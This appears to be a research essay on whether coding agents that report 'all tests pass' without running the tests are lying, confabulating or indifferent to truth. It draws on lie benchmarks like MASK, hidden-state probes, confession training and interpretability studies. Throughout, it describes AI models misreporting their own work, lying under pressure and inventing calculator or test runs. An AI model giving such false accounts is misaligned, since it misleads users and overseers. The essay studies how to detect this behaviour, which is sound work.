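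They also made small edits to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared passing and failing versions that had the same kind of edit. In one model, the probe still reached AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks. Because both groups had similar edits, this result is hard to explain by one group looking odder than the other. Still, an AUC of 0.67 means that the probe misranks about one in three pairs of passing and failing programs.

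These results come closest to showing that a model has information about whether a particular program works. But the model's confidence in its own output predicts correctness about as well as the probes do, so the results don't show that this information is hidden. For one diffusion model, tested on only 19 problems, the probe's AUC was 0.842 and the best confidence measure's was 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe reached 0.677 and the confidence measure 0.703. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are.

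### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it detects. One way to test for use is steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states while the model is working. Miglani and colleagues steered a diffusion model as it wrote code and measured the share of programs that passed:

| What they added to the hidden states | Share of programs that passed |
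|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.433 |
| Random directions of the same size (average) | 0.429 |
| The direction toward passing | 0.388 |
| The direction toward failing | 0.298 |

In a second experiment with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered toward passing, and 5 when steered toward failing. Steering along this direction did more harm than steering at random, so the direction has some effect on what the model writes, but steering did not improve the code. Adding random noise to the hidden states weakened the probe's readings while the share of working programs stayed roughly stable, which suggests that the model was not relying heavily on what the probe read.

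This is poor evidence against belief. Someone can be convinced that their program is broken without knowing how to fix it. As Miglani and colleagues point out, one faulty program may need a different boundary and another a different algorithm, and a general verdict of "wrong" doesn't identify either repair. A belief about whether code works should mainly affect what its holder does next, such as checking the code, warning the user or reporting success. A steering experiment relevant to what a model reports about code it hasn't run would therefore have to keep the program fixed and look for changes in the report.

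### What models say about their chances

Researchers can also ask a model how likely it is to succeed, which needs no access to hidden states and so also works for commercial models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their probability of success before each of 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although successive Anthropic models did improve.

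A second experiment tested whether the estimates go with decisions. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 if it solved a task and costing $1 if it failed. A model with a probability $p$ of success can expect to earn

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. They found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, allowing for some dislike of risk. But the estimates were too high, so the models still made poor choices about which contracts to accept. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

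The match between estimates and decisions is better evidence of belief than a probe score is, because beliefs are supposed to guide choices. But the model gave an estimate and a decision for the same offer, so it may only have kept its decision consistent with an estimate that the question had prompted. The estimates were also about tasks the model had not yet attempted, so, like a hidden state from before the code exists, they can reflect a view of the model's ability but not of a finished program.

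In the third experiment, which was closer to how an agent works, ten models used tools to work on real software problems. After every tool call, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to succeed in the end. All ten were overconfident, and Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The models gave one more estimate after submitting an answer, this time about finished work. Only four of the ten were clearly better at telling successes from failures at that point than after the first step.

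If agents form such estimates without being prompted, their overconfidence means that a false claim about the program is more plausibly an honest mistake than a lie. The ten models were from 2024 and 2025, and current models may judge themselves better.

### A control for the unrun report

Most of the hidden-state evidence comes from small open models and may not carry over to the strongest agents. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed, failures were harder to predict from visible behavior in more capable models. The within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The mistakes of capable models may leave fewer traces, and they would also be hard to find with a probe if the model itself had not detected them.

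In a better experiment, one agent would write many programs for each task, with no way to run them. Researchers would keep the tasks on which some programs pass and others fail, and read the hidden states just before the agent writes its report. If a probe could not separate passing from failing programs within a task, there would be no sign that the agent had any information about its own program beyond the difficulty of the task. If it could, researchers would compare it with a classifier that reads only the code, and with the same probe method applied to another model reading that code. A match would mean that the agent had no special access to the quality of its own work, but it would not rule out belief, since two readers can both believe that a program is broken.

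The last step would be to test whether the agent uses the signal, by steering its state toward "fails" just before the report and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same size. A change in the report's wording would not be enough, because the direction might just make words such as "fail" more likely. The evidence would be better if the agent also reopened the file or asked the user to run the tests.

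## Does asking a model what it believes reveal a belief or create one?

Most tests of honesty in language models ask the model a neutral question, one that gives it no reason to answer falsely, and treat the answer as its belief. Researchers call this belief elicitation. A coding agent, for example, might be asked "Will this program pass its test?" But the agent can reread the program when it gets the question, work out the answer, and so form a belief it didn't have when it wrote its report.

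### How MASK measures lying

*The MASK Benchmark* contains 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The test has four steps:

1. Pressure: the model gets a prompt in which honesty conflicts with some other aim, and its answer is the statement $S$.
2. Belief question: in a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times, without pressure.
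3. Consistency check: for yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers all agree, they count as the model's belief $B$.
4. Comparison: another language model converts each answer into a value for the proposition. If $S$ differs from $B$, the model lied. If $B$ differs from the truth, the model was inaccurate.

A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5 percent, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4 percent of cases.

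Among the models tested in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. Later scores are much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports on its models, lists honesty rates of 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress has not been steady, however, as Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

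If a model can't answer a question or contradicts itself, MASK records "no belief" and does not count a lie, because a lie must be a statement the model believes is false. The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so each "no belief" result raises the score. The small Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1 percent of examples, which gives it a score of 86.9, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4. Yet it was explicitly honest in only 13.9 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for Claude. In the remaining 73 percent, Llama evaded, refused or had no belief.

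The blog post *smarter models lie less* objects to this scoring method and recommends also reporting the share of honest answers. When an appendix to the benchmark's paper excludes the no-belief cases, the link between model size and lying weakens but does not disappear. A coding agent that never formed a belief about how its programs behave would count as perfectly honest about their behavior under the standard score, however many false reports it wrote.

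### Defining a lie by the effect of an incentive

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define lying through probabilities. Let $P(\text{truth})$ be the total probability that a model gives to correct answers. Then

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent}).$$

"Lying intent" means that the prompt contains an instruction or incentive to lie. If a model names the capital of Australia correctly 95 percent of the time, but only 5 percent when told to lie, the two values are 0.05 and 0.95. The second formula applies only to questions whose answer the model knows.

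There is good evidence that the model still has the truth available when it lies about simple facts. Huan and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nearly always answered correctly when asked directly and falsely when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, false answers fell to about the rate without the instruction to lie. Similarly, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 to 81.2 percent by changing its hidden states.

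The definition is harder to apply to code. Suppose an agent has written many faulty programs and, when asked neutrally, correctly says that 40 of them will fail. When it expects a reward for finished work, it reports success on 30 of those 40, so the formula gives 30/40, or 0.75. But the neutral answers show only that the agent could find the faults when asked. When it expected a reward, the agent may have found the faults and hidden them, or it may not have looked for them.

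### Why code is different from stored facts

A model can't calculate the US poverty rate from a question about it. If it gives the same correct answer three times, it is almost certainly using stored information that it also had when it made its statement under pressure. But it can calculate what `solution` returns for [5, 8, 7, 1] from the code, so three matching answers may mean only that the program has one output and the model can find it each time. The consistency check is meant to show that a belief is firmly held, but here it can't show that the model held the belief before it was asked.

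MASK avoids pressure prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because such prompts might change what the model believes. When a model is asked about code, even a neutral question can change its belief by leading it to go back to evidence it had not used.

MASK omits the belief question in one category of examples because the system prompt gives the model the relevant facts, and the researchers assume the model knows them. An agent's claim that it ran its tests is much like these examples, but its claim about the program's behavior is not, because the session record contains the code but not the result of running it.

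*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out a similar problem with MASK's scenarios. When its researchers asked several models whether the prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use, newer and larger models mostly found them implausible. The paper leaves open whether those models already believed the scenarios were unreal or formed that belief only when asked.

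### Asking about the faulty program

In the running example, the agent has written the faulty `solution`, and the project's test checks that it returns 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1]. Suppose researchers ask the agent the MASK questions after it reports that all tests pass.

If the agent can reason first, it will probably trace the loop through positions 1 and 3, get 1 and answer that the test fails. It will do the same the second and third time. Its answers are consistent and contradict the report, so the verdict is that it lied. If it has to answer immediately, it may go by the function's purpose and say each time that the test passes. Those answers match the report, so the verdict is an honest error. If its immediate answers vary, the verdict is that it has no belief. The agent was in the same state when it wrote the report in all three cases, so the verdicts differ only because of what happened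 afterward.

Models predict program outputs much better when they can reason at length, so for many programs a model's answer depends on reasoning it does after being asked.

Asking an agent what it believes before it writes its report ensures that any belief comes before the report, but the question also changes the session. An agent that traces the program to answer and finds the fault will probably fix it, so there will be no false report to explain. If it leaves the fault and reports success, it is lying, but the lie doesn't show what it would have believed if nobody had asked. Even an immediate answer becomes part of the agent's input and may influence the report.

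Asking an agent what it believes after it has written its report keeps the question from influencing the report, but the report can still influence the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) studied the confidence models express in answers they have already given, and its title states the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in an answer attributed to the model with its confidence in the same answer attributed to the user. So an agent may stand by its report because it tends to agree with itself. Researchers could present the code as someone else's, but the agent may judge its own code differently.

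### Can a better question avoid the problem?

#### Answers without reasoning

One remedy is to forbid reasoning, so that the model has no time to trace the program. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this by showing a model its earlier answer and asking it to pick one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without explanation. This rules out a written trace, but the model still computes something when it reads the question, and it might work out the result of a program as short as `solution` for the first time then. An immediate answer of "fails" shows that the model could easily produce this information, but it may have had only a disposition to believe it before being asked.

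The wording of a question can also change the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that approval, criticism and even irrelevant remarks in a prompt raised models' stated confidence and weakened its connection to the probabilities the models gave to their answers. A question that begins with praise is therefore a poor way to find out what an agent thinks of its program. Simply asking for confidence had a smaller effect. It left accuracy unchanged and modestly shifted the internal probabilities of models trained only to predict text.

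#### Bets and choices

Bets avoid asking for an opinion directly. Suppose the agent can gain $r$ points if the program fails and lose one point if it passes. If it thinks the chance of failure is $p$, it expects to gain

$$rp - (1-p),$$

which is positive when $p$ is above $1/(r+1)$. An agent that accepts the bet at 4 points but declines it at 2 acts as if the chance of failure were between 20 and 33 percent. Smolin and Wilder used bets with these odds alongside equivalent decisions worded in other ways. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in different words, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest model. In the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90 percent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. So bets may add little for a strong model, and like questions, they give it a reason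 to examine the code.

Choices that a model makes anyway are more useful evidence of its beliefs than its answers when asked about them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes a test for whether a model's choices contain information that its stated beliefs leave out. If a stated probability fully expresses what the model believes, the model's choices should not help predict the truth once that probability is known. In medical diagnosis tasks, the choices did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. The test collected beliefs and choices in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other.

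Researchers could record whether a coding agent reopens a file or offers to run the tests before anyone asks about the result. If the agent later states 90 percent confidence in every program but had reopened the faulty ones more often, something in it was responding to the faults before the question, and its stated confidence did not reflect this. The absence of this pattern would prove little, because an agent that acted and answered at random would not show it either.

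Researchers can also ask a less leading question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of a prompt most likely had. For many of the MASK prompts, the model answered AI safety researcher, although the question didn't suggest that the scenario was a test. Researchers could similarly ask a coding agent, "What would you do next?" If the agent proposes to fix the loop, it may have noticed the fault earlier, or it may have found it while thinking about what to do.

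#### A copy at the moment of the report

Researchers can stop the agent just before it writes "all tests pass", copy the session, and question the copy while the original continues, which nobody can do with a person. The copy has the same weights and input, so its hidden states are the same up to that point. It has not yet reported that the tests pass, and its answer can't affect what the original writes.

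The copy needs the whole session because a fresh conversation, such as MASK uses, may bring out a different belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says it believes, or in how it acts, after it has taken in more context. This can happen without anyone trying to persuade the model, for instance while it reads or does research. In an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini maintained this under most questioning, and the researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that a model's answers generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning.

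A copy of the model faces the same question as the original would, and can work out the answer just as easily. If the copy immediately says that the program fails, the original could have said so at that moment. This is the best evidence we can get from questions alone, but it doesn't show that the original had already drawn that conclusion or would have used it.

### What inconsistent answers mean

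MASK records inconsistent answers as "no belief", but a weak belief or a poor question could also produce them. Suppose a model answers "passes" with probability $p$ each time and otherwise "fails", independently of its other answers. The chance that $n$ answers all agree is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of "passes" each time | Three answers agree | Five answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
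| 60% | 28% | 9% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |

A model that guesses at random between "passes" and "fails" would give three matching answers a quarter of the time if asked the same question three times. A model that leans heavily toward "passes" could still give mixed answers more than a quarter of the time. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model answers "passes", but that rate need not equal its confidence. A model that is 60 percent confident may answer "passes" every time because that is its best guess, and a model with no view may do the same by default.

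A vague question can make a model seem inconsistent when it isn't. If a function's test is badly chosen, a model can answer no to "Does the function work?" and yes to "Does the function pass its test?" Rephrasing the question helps to find such problems. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests factual questions in 30 equivalent wordings, and also varies the instructions and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. If answers are steady within each wording but differ between wordings, the wording is affecting them. If they vary within a single wording, the model has either no view or a weak one. Its choices might show which, since even a weak belief should influence them slightly.

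When a change in wording changes the result, the cause may be the model rather than the method. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negative ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but did better than chance on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper concluded that the failure came from the weaker model's inconsistency rather than from the probes. By the same reasoning, if a stronger model answers questions about code consistently, the questions are probably clear enough. But a stronger model may also be better at guessing what an unclear question means.

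### Does a confession show an earlier belief?

An agent that admits its report was false may seem to be confessing to a lie. The MASK Benchmark used such admissions to check its method. It followed GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, for example by taking the model out of its role. The model's own account agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of the cases that the benchmark had judged clearly a lie or clearly honest. For stored facts, this is reasonable support for the benchmark's verdicts.

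Developers can also train models to admit falsehoods. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant gives a true or false answer and then honestly says which it was. Afterward, the model was also much more likely to reveal goals it had been instructed to conceal. The order and form of the questions affected its answers, and starting with open questions led to more denials.

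The hidden goals were in the model's instructions, so it had the relevant information all along, but an agent doesn't have the relevant information about a fault it has yet to notice. The training also rewards the model for judging an earlier answer correctly, whatever it thought when it gave that answer. "My previous response was false" can be an honest statement by a model that has only just discovered the error.

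OpenAI's confession training raises the same issue. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its own answer did it, and notes any uncertainties.

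In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts are wrong, and later confesses that it did not comply. The confession alone does not show that the model doubted the counts when it wrote the letter, because it could have discovered the error by counting the words for the confession. But before the letter, the model had written in its reasoning that the counts "may not be exact", so it had at least a doubt at the time.

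A coding agent might similarly confess that it never ran the tests and that `solution` fails because its loop starts from 1. When the agent wrote its report, its input already showed that it hadn't run the tests. But it may have found the loop error by rereading the code for the confession. Confession training encourages this rereading because finding another fault makes the confession more accurate.

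Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess more often when they broke a requirement out of confusion than when they broke it intentionally. A confession is therefore some evidence that the model was aware of the problem earlier. This evidence is weaker for code, because an agent that was confused when it wrote its report can later clear up the confusion by tracing the program.

While confessing, a model can also draw on the hidden states from its original work, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether this makes confessions about a model's own sessions more accurate than confessions about another model's. For reports about unrun programs, the comparison would need sessions whose faults are equally easy to see. If an agent found no more faults in its own work than in another agent's, code review could explain its confessions. If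 it found more in its own work, it would probably be using information retained from writing the program, though that could be a memory of how it built the loop rather than a belief that the loop was wrong.

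## When is a false test report confabulation or indifference to truth?

If an agent never worked out whether its program passes, its report that "all tests pass" can't have come from a view about the program. The agent may have confabulated, meaning it filled a gap with a plausible account and took that account to be true. Or it may have written the sentence without regard to whether it was true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

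### Confabulation in people

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, trace the frequent use of the word "confabulation" to around 1900. Psychiatrists used it for patients with severe memory loss, many of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that usually results from long-term heavy drinking. A patient who has been in the hospital for weeks might tell a doctor who asks about yesterday that he spent the day at his old job. Doctors also use the word for people with Anton's syndrome, who have gone blind but insist that they can see. Psychologists have since found confabulation in healthy people explaining their own choices.

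One of the best-known cases of confabulation comes from experiments that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux carried out in the 1970s with a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of his brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left half controlled his speech. The experimenters briefly showed a chicken claw to the left half and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked P.S. to point to matching pictures from a set. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

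The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had never seen. P.S. gave a reason that fitted everything he was aware of and showed no sign of doubting it, though he could have said he didn't know why his left hand had picked the shovel. The experimenters could tell the reason was wrong only because they knew what they had shown to each half of his brain.

William Hirstein's *Brain Fiction* (2005) defines confabulation as making a claim that one believes with confidence, when the claim is poorly grounded and one should know that but doesn't. The claim need not be false. An amnesic patient who describes yesterday correctly, but only by luck, has still confabulated. An agent that claims success without any basis could likewise be confabulating even if its program works.

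### Does an unrun report fit?

Whether a false test report is confabulation depends on four conditions: there is a gap, a fluent account fills it, the speaker is unaware of the gap, and the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. For the claim that the agent ran the tests, a full transcript can confirm the first two, because the log contains no run and the agent reported one. For the claim that the program passes, the transcript shows the account but can't fully establish the gap, because the network may have worked out the result internally.

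A transcript can sometimes show that the agent was aware of the gap or intended to deceive, but it can't confirm the absence of either. An agent that writes in its reasoning "I can't run the tests here, so I'll just say they pass" is aware that it has no test result to report. The absence of such a remark proves little, because outsiders often see only a short summary of the agent's reasoning.

The agent also had better access to the facts than P.S. did. The speaking half of his brain had no way to find out about the snow, whereas the agent's input normally contains the whole session. An agent that doesn't notice that no test was run is more like a patient with Anton's syndrome, who doesn't notice that he is blind. This makes it easier to call the agent's claim confabulation under Hirstein's definition, since the agent should have known that the claim had no basis.

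The agent probably fills the gap with how such tasks usually end. In much of the text that models learn from, a programmer who reports a finished change has run the tests and seen them pass. The hospital patient likewise describes a day at work, which used to be an ordinary day for him.

### Soft and hard bullshit

Frankfurt argued that a liar tries to lead the hearer away from what the liar believes is true, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether the statement is true and hides only that indifference.

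Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it has some, they come from its design, which aims at text that could pass for a person's, and truth matters only as far as it makes the text convincing. ChatGPT differs from a rock, which is also indifferent to truth, because it produces sentences that look like assertions. The three also think that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, because it is built to come across as a speaker with beliefs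 and intentions.

A speaker can be indifferent to the truth and still be right most of the time. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 80 of which pass their tests, and reports success every time without checking. Its reports are 80 percent accurate, but they don't help the user tell the working programs from the faulty ones. Another agent reports success on 76 of the 80 working programs and 8 of the 20 faulty ones. When this agent reports success, the chance that the program works is 76/84, or about 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for the first agent, so its reports depend on something about the program.

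The first agent's reports don't depend on whether the particular program works, but the agent could be either indifferent to the truth or overconfident. An agent that sincerely trusts all its own code would also report success 100 times.

### Objections to both words

Wyatt's *Output first* sets out three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan raised in 2025 to the argument that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Second, a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, and it is very doubtful that a model could care. Third, the argument implies that everything a model writes is bullshit, including useful work. Wyatt gives the example that people would call a list of five nonexistent articles bullshit, but not a report that finds real flaws in a draft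 paper.

Gunkel and Coghlan want to judge the output and leave the speaker's attitude aside. Wyatt develops this into a definition on which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. A user who reads "all tests pass" wants to know whether the program works, and a false report doesn't help, so it is bullshit on this definition whatever the agent believed. But that also limits the definition's use, because a lie, an honest error and a confabulation in the same words would all count as bullshit.

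Pantsar and Fabry reject both "confabulation" and "bullshit" for chatbot mistakes. They treat the words as metaphors, which explain something new by comparing it to something familiar. A metaphor fails if the two things are too different, if their parts can't be matched up in a workable way, or if the familiar thing is unclear. "Confabulation" is unclear because researchers apply it to several different phenomena. Narrowing it to false memories doesn't help, they argue, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. People also confabulate to make sense of their own lives, and there is no evidence that chatbots do.

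Pantsar and Fabry object that the term "soft bullshit" credits a chatbot with an activity and an agenda. They think the case for "hard bullshit" confuses having intentions with behaving in a way that people can describe as intentional, and that it shifts attention from the chatbot to its developers' aims. They prefer plain descriptions such as "inaccurate" or "wrong".

Pantsar and Fabry's point about memory is less convincing for coding agents, because an agent has a session in which it did some things and not others. They quote a definition by Robins, on which a person confabulates a memory if what she seems to remember has no relation to any event in her past. An agent that reports "I ran the tests" at the end of a session without a test run comes close to meeting this definition. It is still unclear whether anything in the agent corresponds to seeming to remember.

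The word "wrong" can't fully replace the words that Pantsar and Fabry would discard, because it doesn't cover a baseless report that happens to be true and doesn't help anyone decide how to prevent another baseless report. An agent that mistakes its account for the truth might only need a reminder to check its log before reporting. That reminder would probably help less with an agent whose reports don't depend on the truth at all.

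### Does training for correctness remove the indifference?

Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models with appropriate guardrails need not bullshit. She thinks the tendency depends on the particular speaker, as it does with people. Developers now reward many models for code that passes its tests, so whether code works influences what these models learn to write.

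But this reward is for the program, and the report may not affect it. If an automatic grader runs the tests and ignores the final message, the same program earns the same reward whether the agent's report is true or false. If a person or another model also reads the message, a confident but false "all tests pass" may even score better than "I did not run the tests". Such training could make an agent careful about its code but indifferent to whether what it says about the code is true.

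Developers would also have to reward accurate reports, as OpenAI's confession training rewards accurate confessions. This would be easiest for the claim that the tests ran, because a program can check it against the log. An agent trained this way might stop inventing test runs but still write "the code works" whether or not it does. Indifference to truth therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of claim.

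### A calculation that left no trace

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, while it claimed to be calculating. The network's individual units are hard to interpret because each serves many unrelated purposes, so the Anthropic researchers trained a substitute that approximately reproduces the network's calculations using 30 million features. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or the number 5. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer.

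They compared three cases:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | A step-by-step solution | The model computed the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| The same cosine, with the user's own answer as a hint | A step-by-step solution | The model worked backward from the hint |

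In the third case, the user suggested 4 as the answer to a problem that multiplies a cosine by 5. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The correct value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's steps led to the new answer. In the square root problem, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

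Lindsey and colleagues also checked the third case by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, so these features had helped to produce that number. The same check isn't possible in the second case, because the graph contained no calculation to suppress.

The model could have done a calculation that the graph doesn't show. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network copies the original imperfectly. They also point out that the model could have improved its guess without calculating the cosine, because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. They couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because their method doesn't trace how a model selects which parts of its input to attend to.

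The model's claim to have used a calculator resembles an agent's claim to have run its tests. The model's claim was false whatever happened inside the network, because it had no calculator. The number it gave is more like the agent's claim that the program passes. For that number, the graph provides some evidence that no hidden calculation supported the answer, which a transcript cannot provide.

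Lindsey and colleagues call the second case bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but the graph doesn't rule out confabulation. The graph is evidence about how the model produced its answer, and people can believe an answer they guessed. P.S. hadn't worked out the real reason he chose the shovel either, yet he seems to have believed the reason he gave.

#### Gaps that the model can detect

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, contains a closer parallel to P.S. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the 1, which isn't the process it used. Unlike this kind of arithmetic, a test run leaves a record in the text that the model can read.

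The same research offers evidence on whether a model can be aware of a gap in its knowledge. By default, certain features lead Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppresses these features, and Claude answers. For an unknown name, Michael Batkin, they stay active and Claude declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same kind of error can occur without intervention when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person.

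An agent might similarly have a signal that its code is untested, and the familiar look of a finished task could suppress that signal. Confabulation would then describe a false test report well, since the agent would be unaware that the code was untested when it wrote the report. It would be a poor description if the signal stayed active while the agent wrote that the tests had passed.

#### Later studies

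*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports an audit that searched models' answers for a false claim much like "I ran the tests", namely that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and a review by two experts confirmed that the model had invented the run in ten of them. Answers that hedged, announced a plan or worked out the result by hand did not count. Ten is a minimum, because the search relied on particular wordings. The audit did not examine the models' reasoning or hidden states, so any of the ten could be a lie, a confabulation or bullshit.

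*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied steps in written reasoning that may look like checking but seem to accomplish nothing. It tracked the probability models assigned to their answers across 1,704 such steps in 314 cases. The preferred answer never changed, and in 90.1 percent of the steps its probability moved by less than 0.001. The paper calls these steps "confabulated" and argues that genuine checking would have led to at least a few revisions. That is plausible, although checking a correct answer also leaves it unchanged. The result still gives some reason for caution when an agent writes only "I've double-checked the loop."

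A newer Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not have written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally detects a bug in code it was asked to read. If the lens showed "bug" just before an agent wrote "all tests pass", it would be harder to argue that the agent believed its report. The absence of such a concept would be only weak evidence that the agent did believe it, because the lens captures unspoken concepts only approximately and mostly finds those that correspond to a single token.

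### A baseless belief or none

A confabulator "genuinely" believes the story and may defend it against counterarguments, according to Bortolotti and Cox, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote. A confabulated report is therefore not a lie, even if lying only requires asserting something one doesn't believe. An indifferent report can be a lie on that definition, because the speaker may have no belief about the matter.

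Confabulation is also close to honest error, since the speaker believes the statement in both cases, but an honest error has some basis. An agent whose programs nearly always work has some reason to expect the next one to work, so believing that a faulty program passes may be an ordinary mistake. But its track record gives it no reason to believe that it ran the tests in this session. If it believes that it did, and no faulty summary misled it, confabulation is the better description.

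If the user reports an error, an agent that believes its test report should first look for the cause elsewhere. An agent with no view might immediately reply "You're right, the tests fail", with as little basis as it had for saying they passed. This reply can look honest even though the agent still hasn't checked. Models also tend to agree with users, and sometimes stand by their earlier answers, for reasons unrelated to belief, so a single reply is weak evidence of whether the agent believed its report.

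## When is failing to check motivated inattention, and when is it willful ignorance?

A coding agent can often run a project's tests with a single command. If it reports success without running them, both the false report and the failure to run the tests need explaining. The agent may have suspected that its program fails and avoided finding out, which would be willful ignorance. Or an incentive may have kept it from looking without the agent ever deciding not to, which would be motivated inattention.

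### Suspecting the truth and leaving it unconfirmed

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that a colleague once warned him never to accept an invitation to visit a concentration camp. Speer asked nobody what was happening there, because he did not want to know. Whether he knew so little is disputed, but Lynch, in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception*, takes the story at face value as a standard case of willful ignorance. In an example Lynch invents, Burke has symptoms that could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and usually fatal disease, and he stays away from the doctor because he would rather not know which he has.

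On Lynch's analysis, a person is willfully ignorant of something under six conditions:

1. It is true.
2. The person has a warranted suspicion that it is true.
3. The person knows of a way to find out.
4. Finding out would not be excessively demanding.
5. The person avoids finding out because they don't want to know.
6. The person should know it, or at least arguably should.

In the running example, `solution` fails its test. The agent knows how to run the test and could do so easily, and the user is relying on the result. Whether the agent was willfully ignorant therefore depends on whether it suspected the failure and whether it skipped the test because it didn't want to know.

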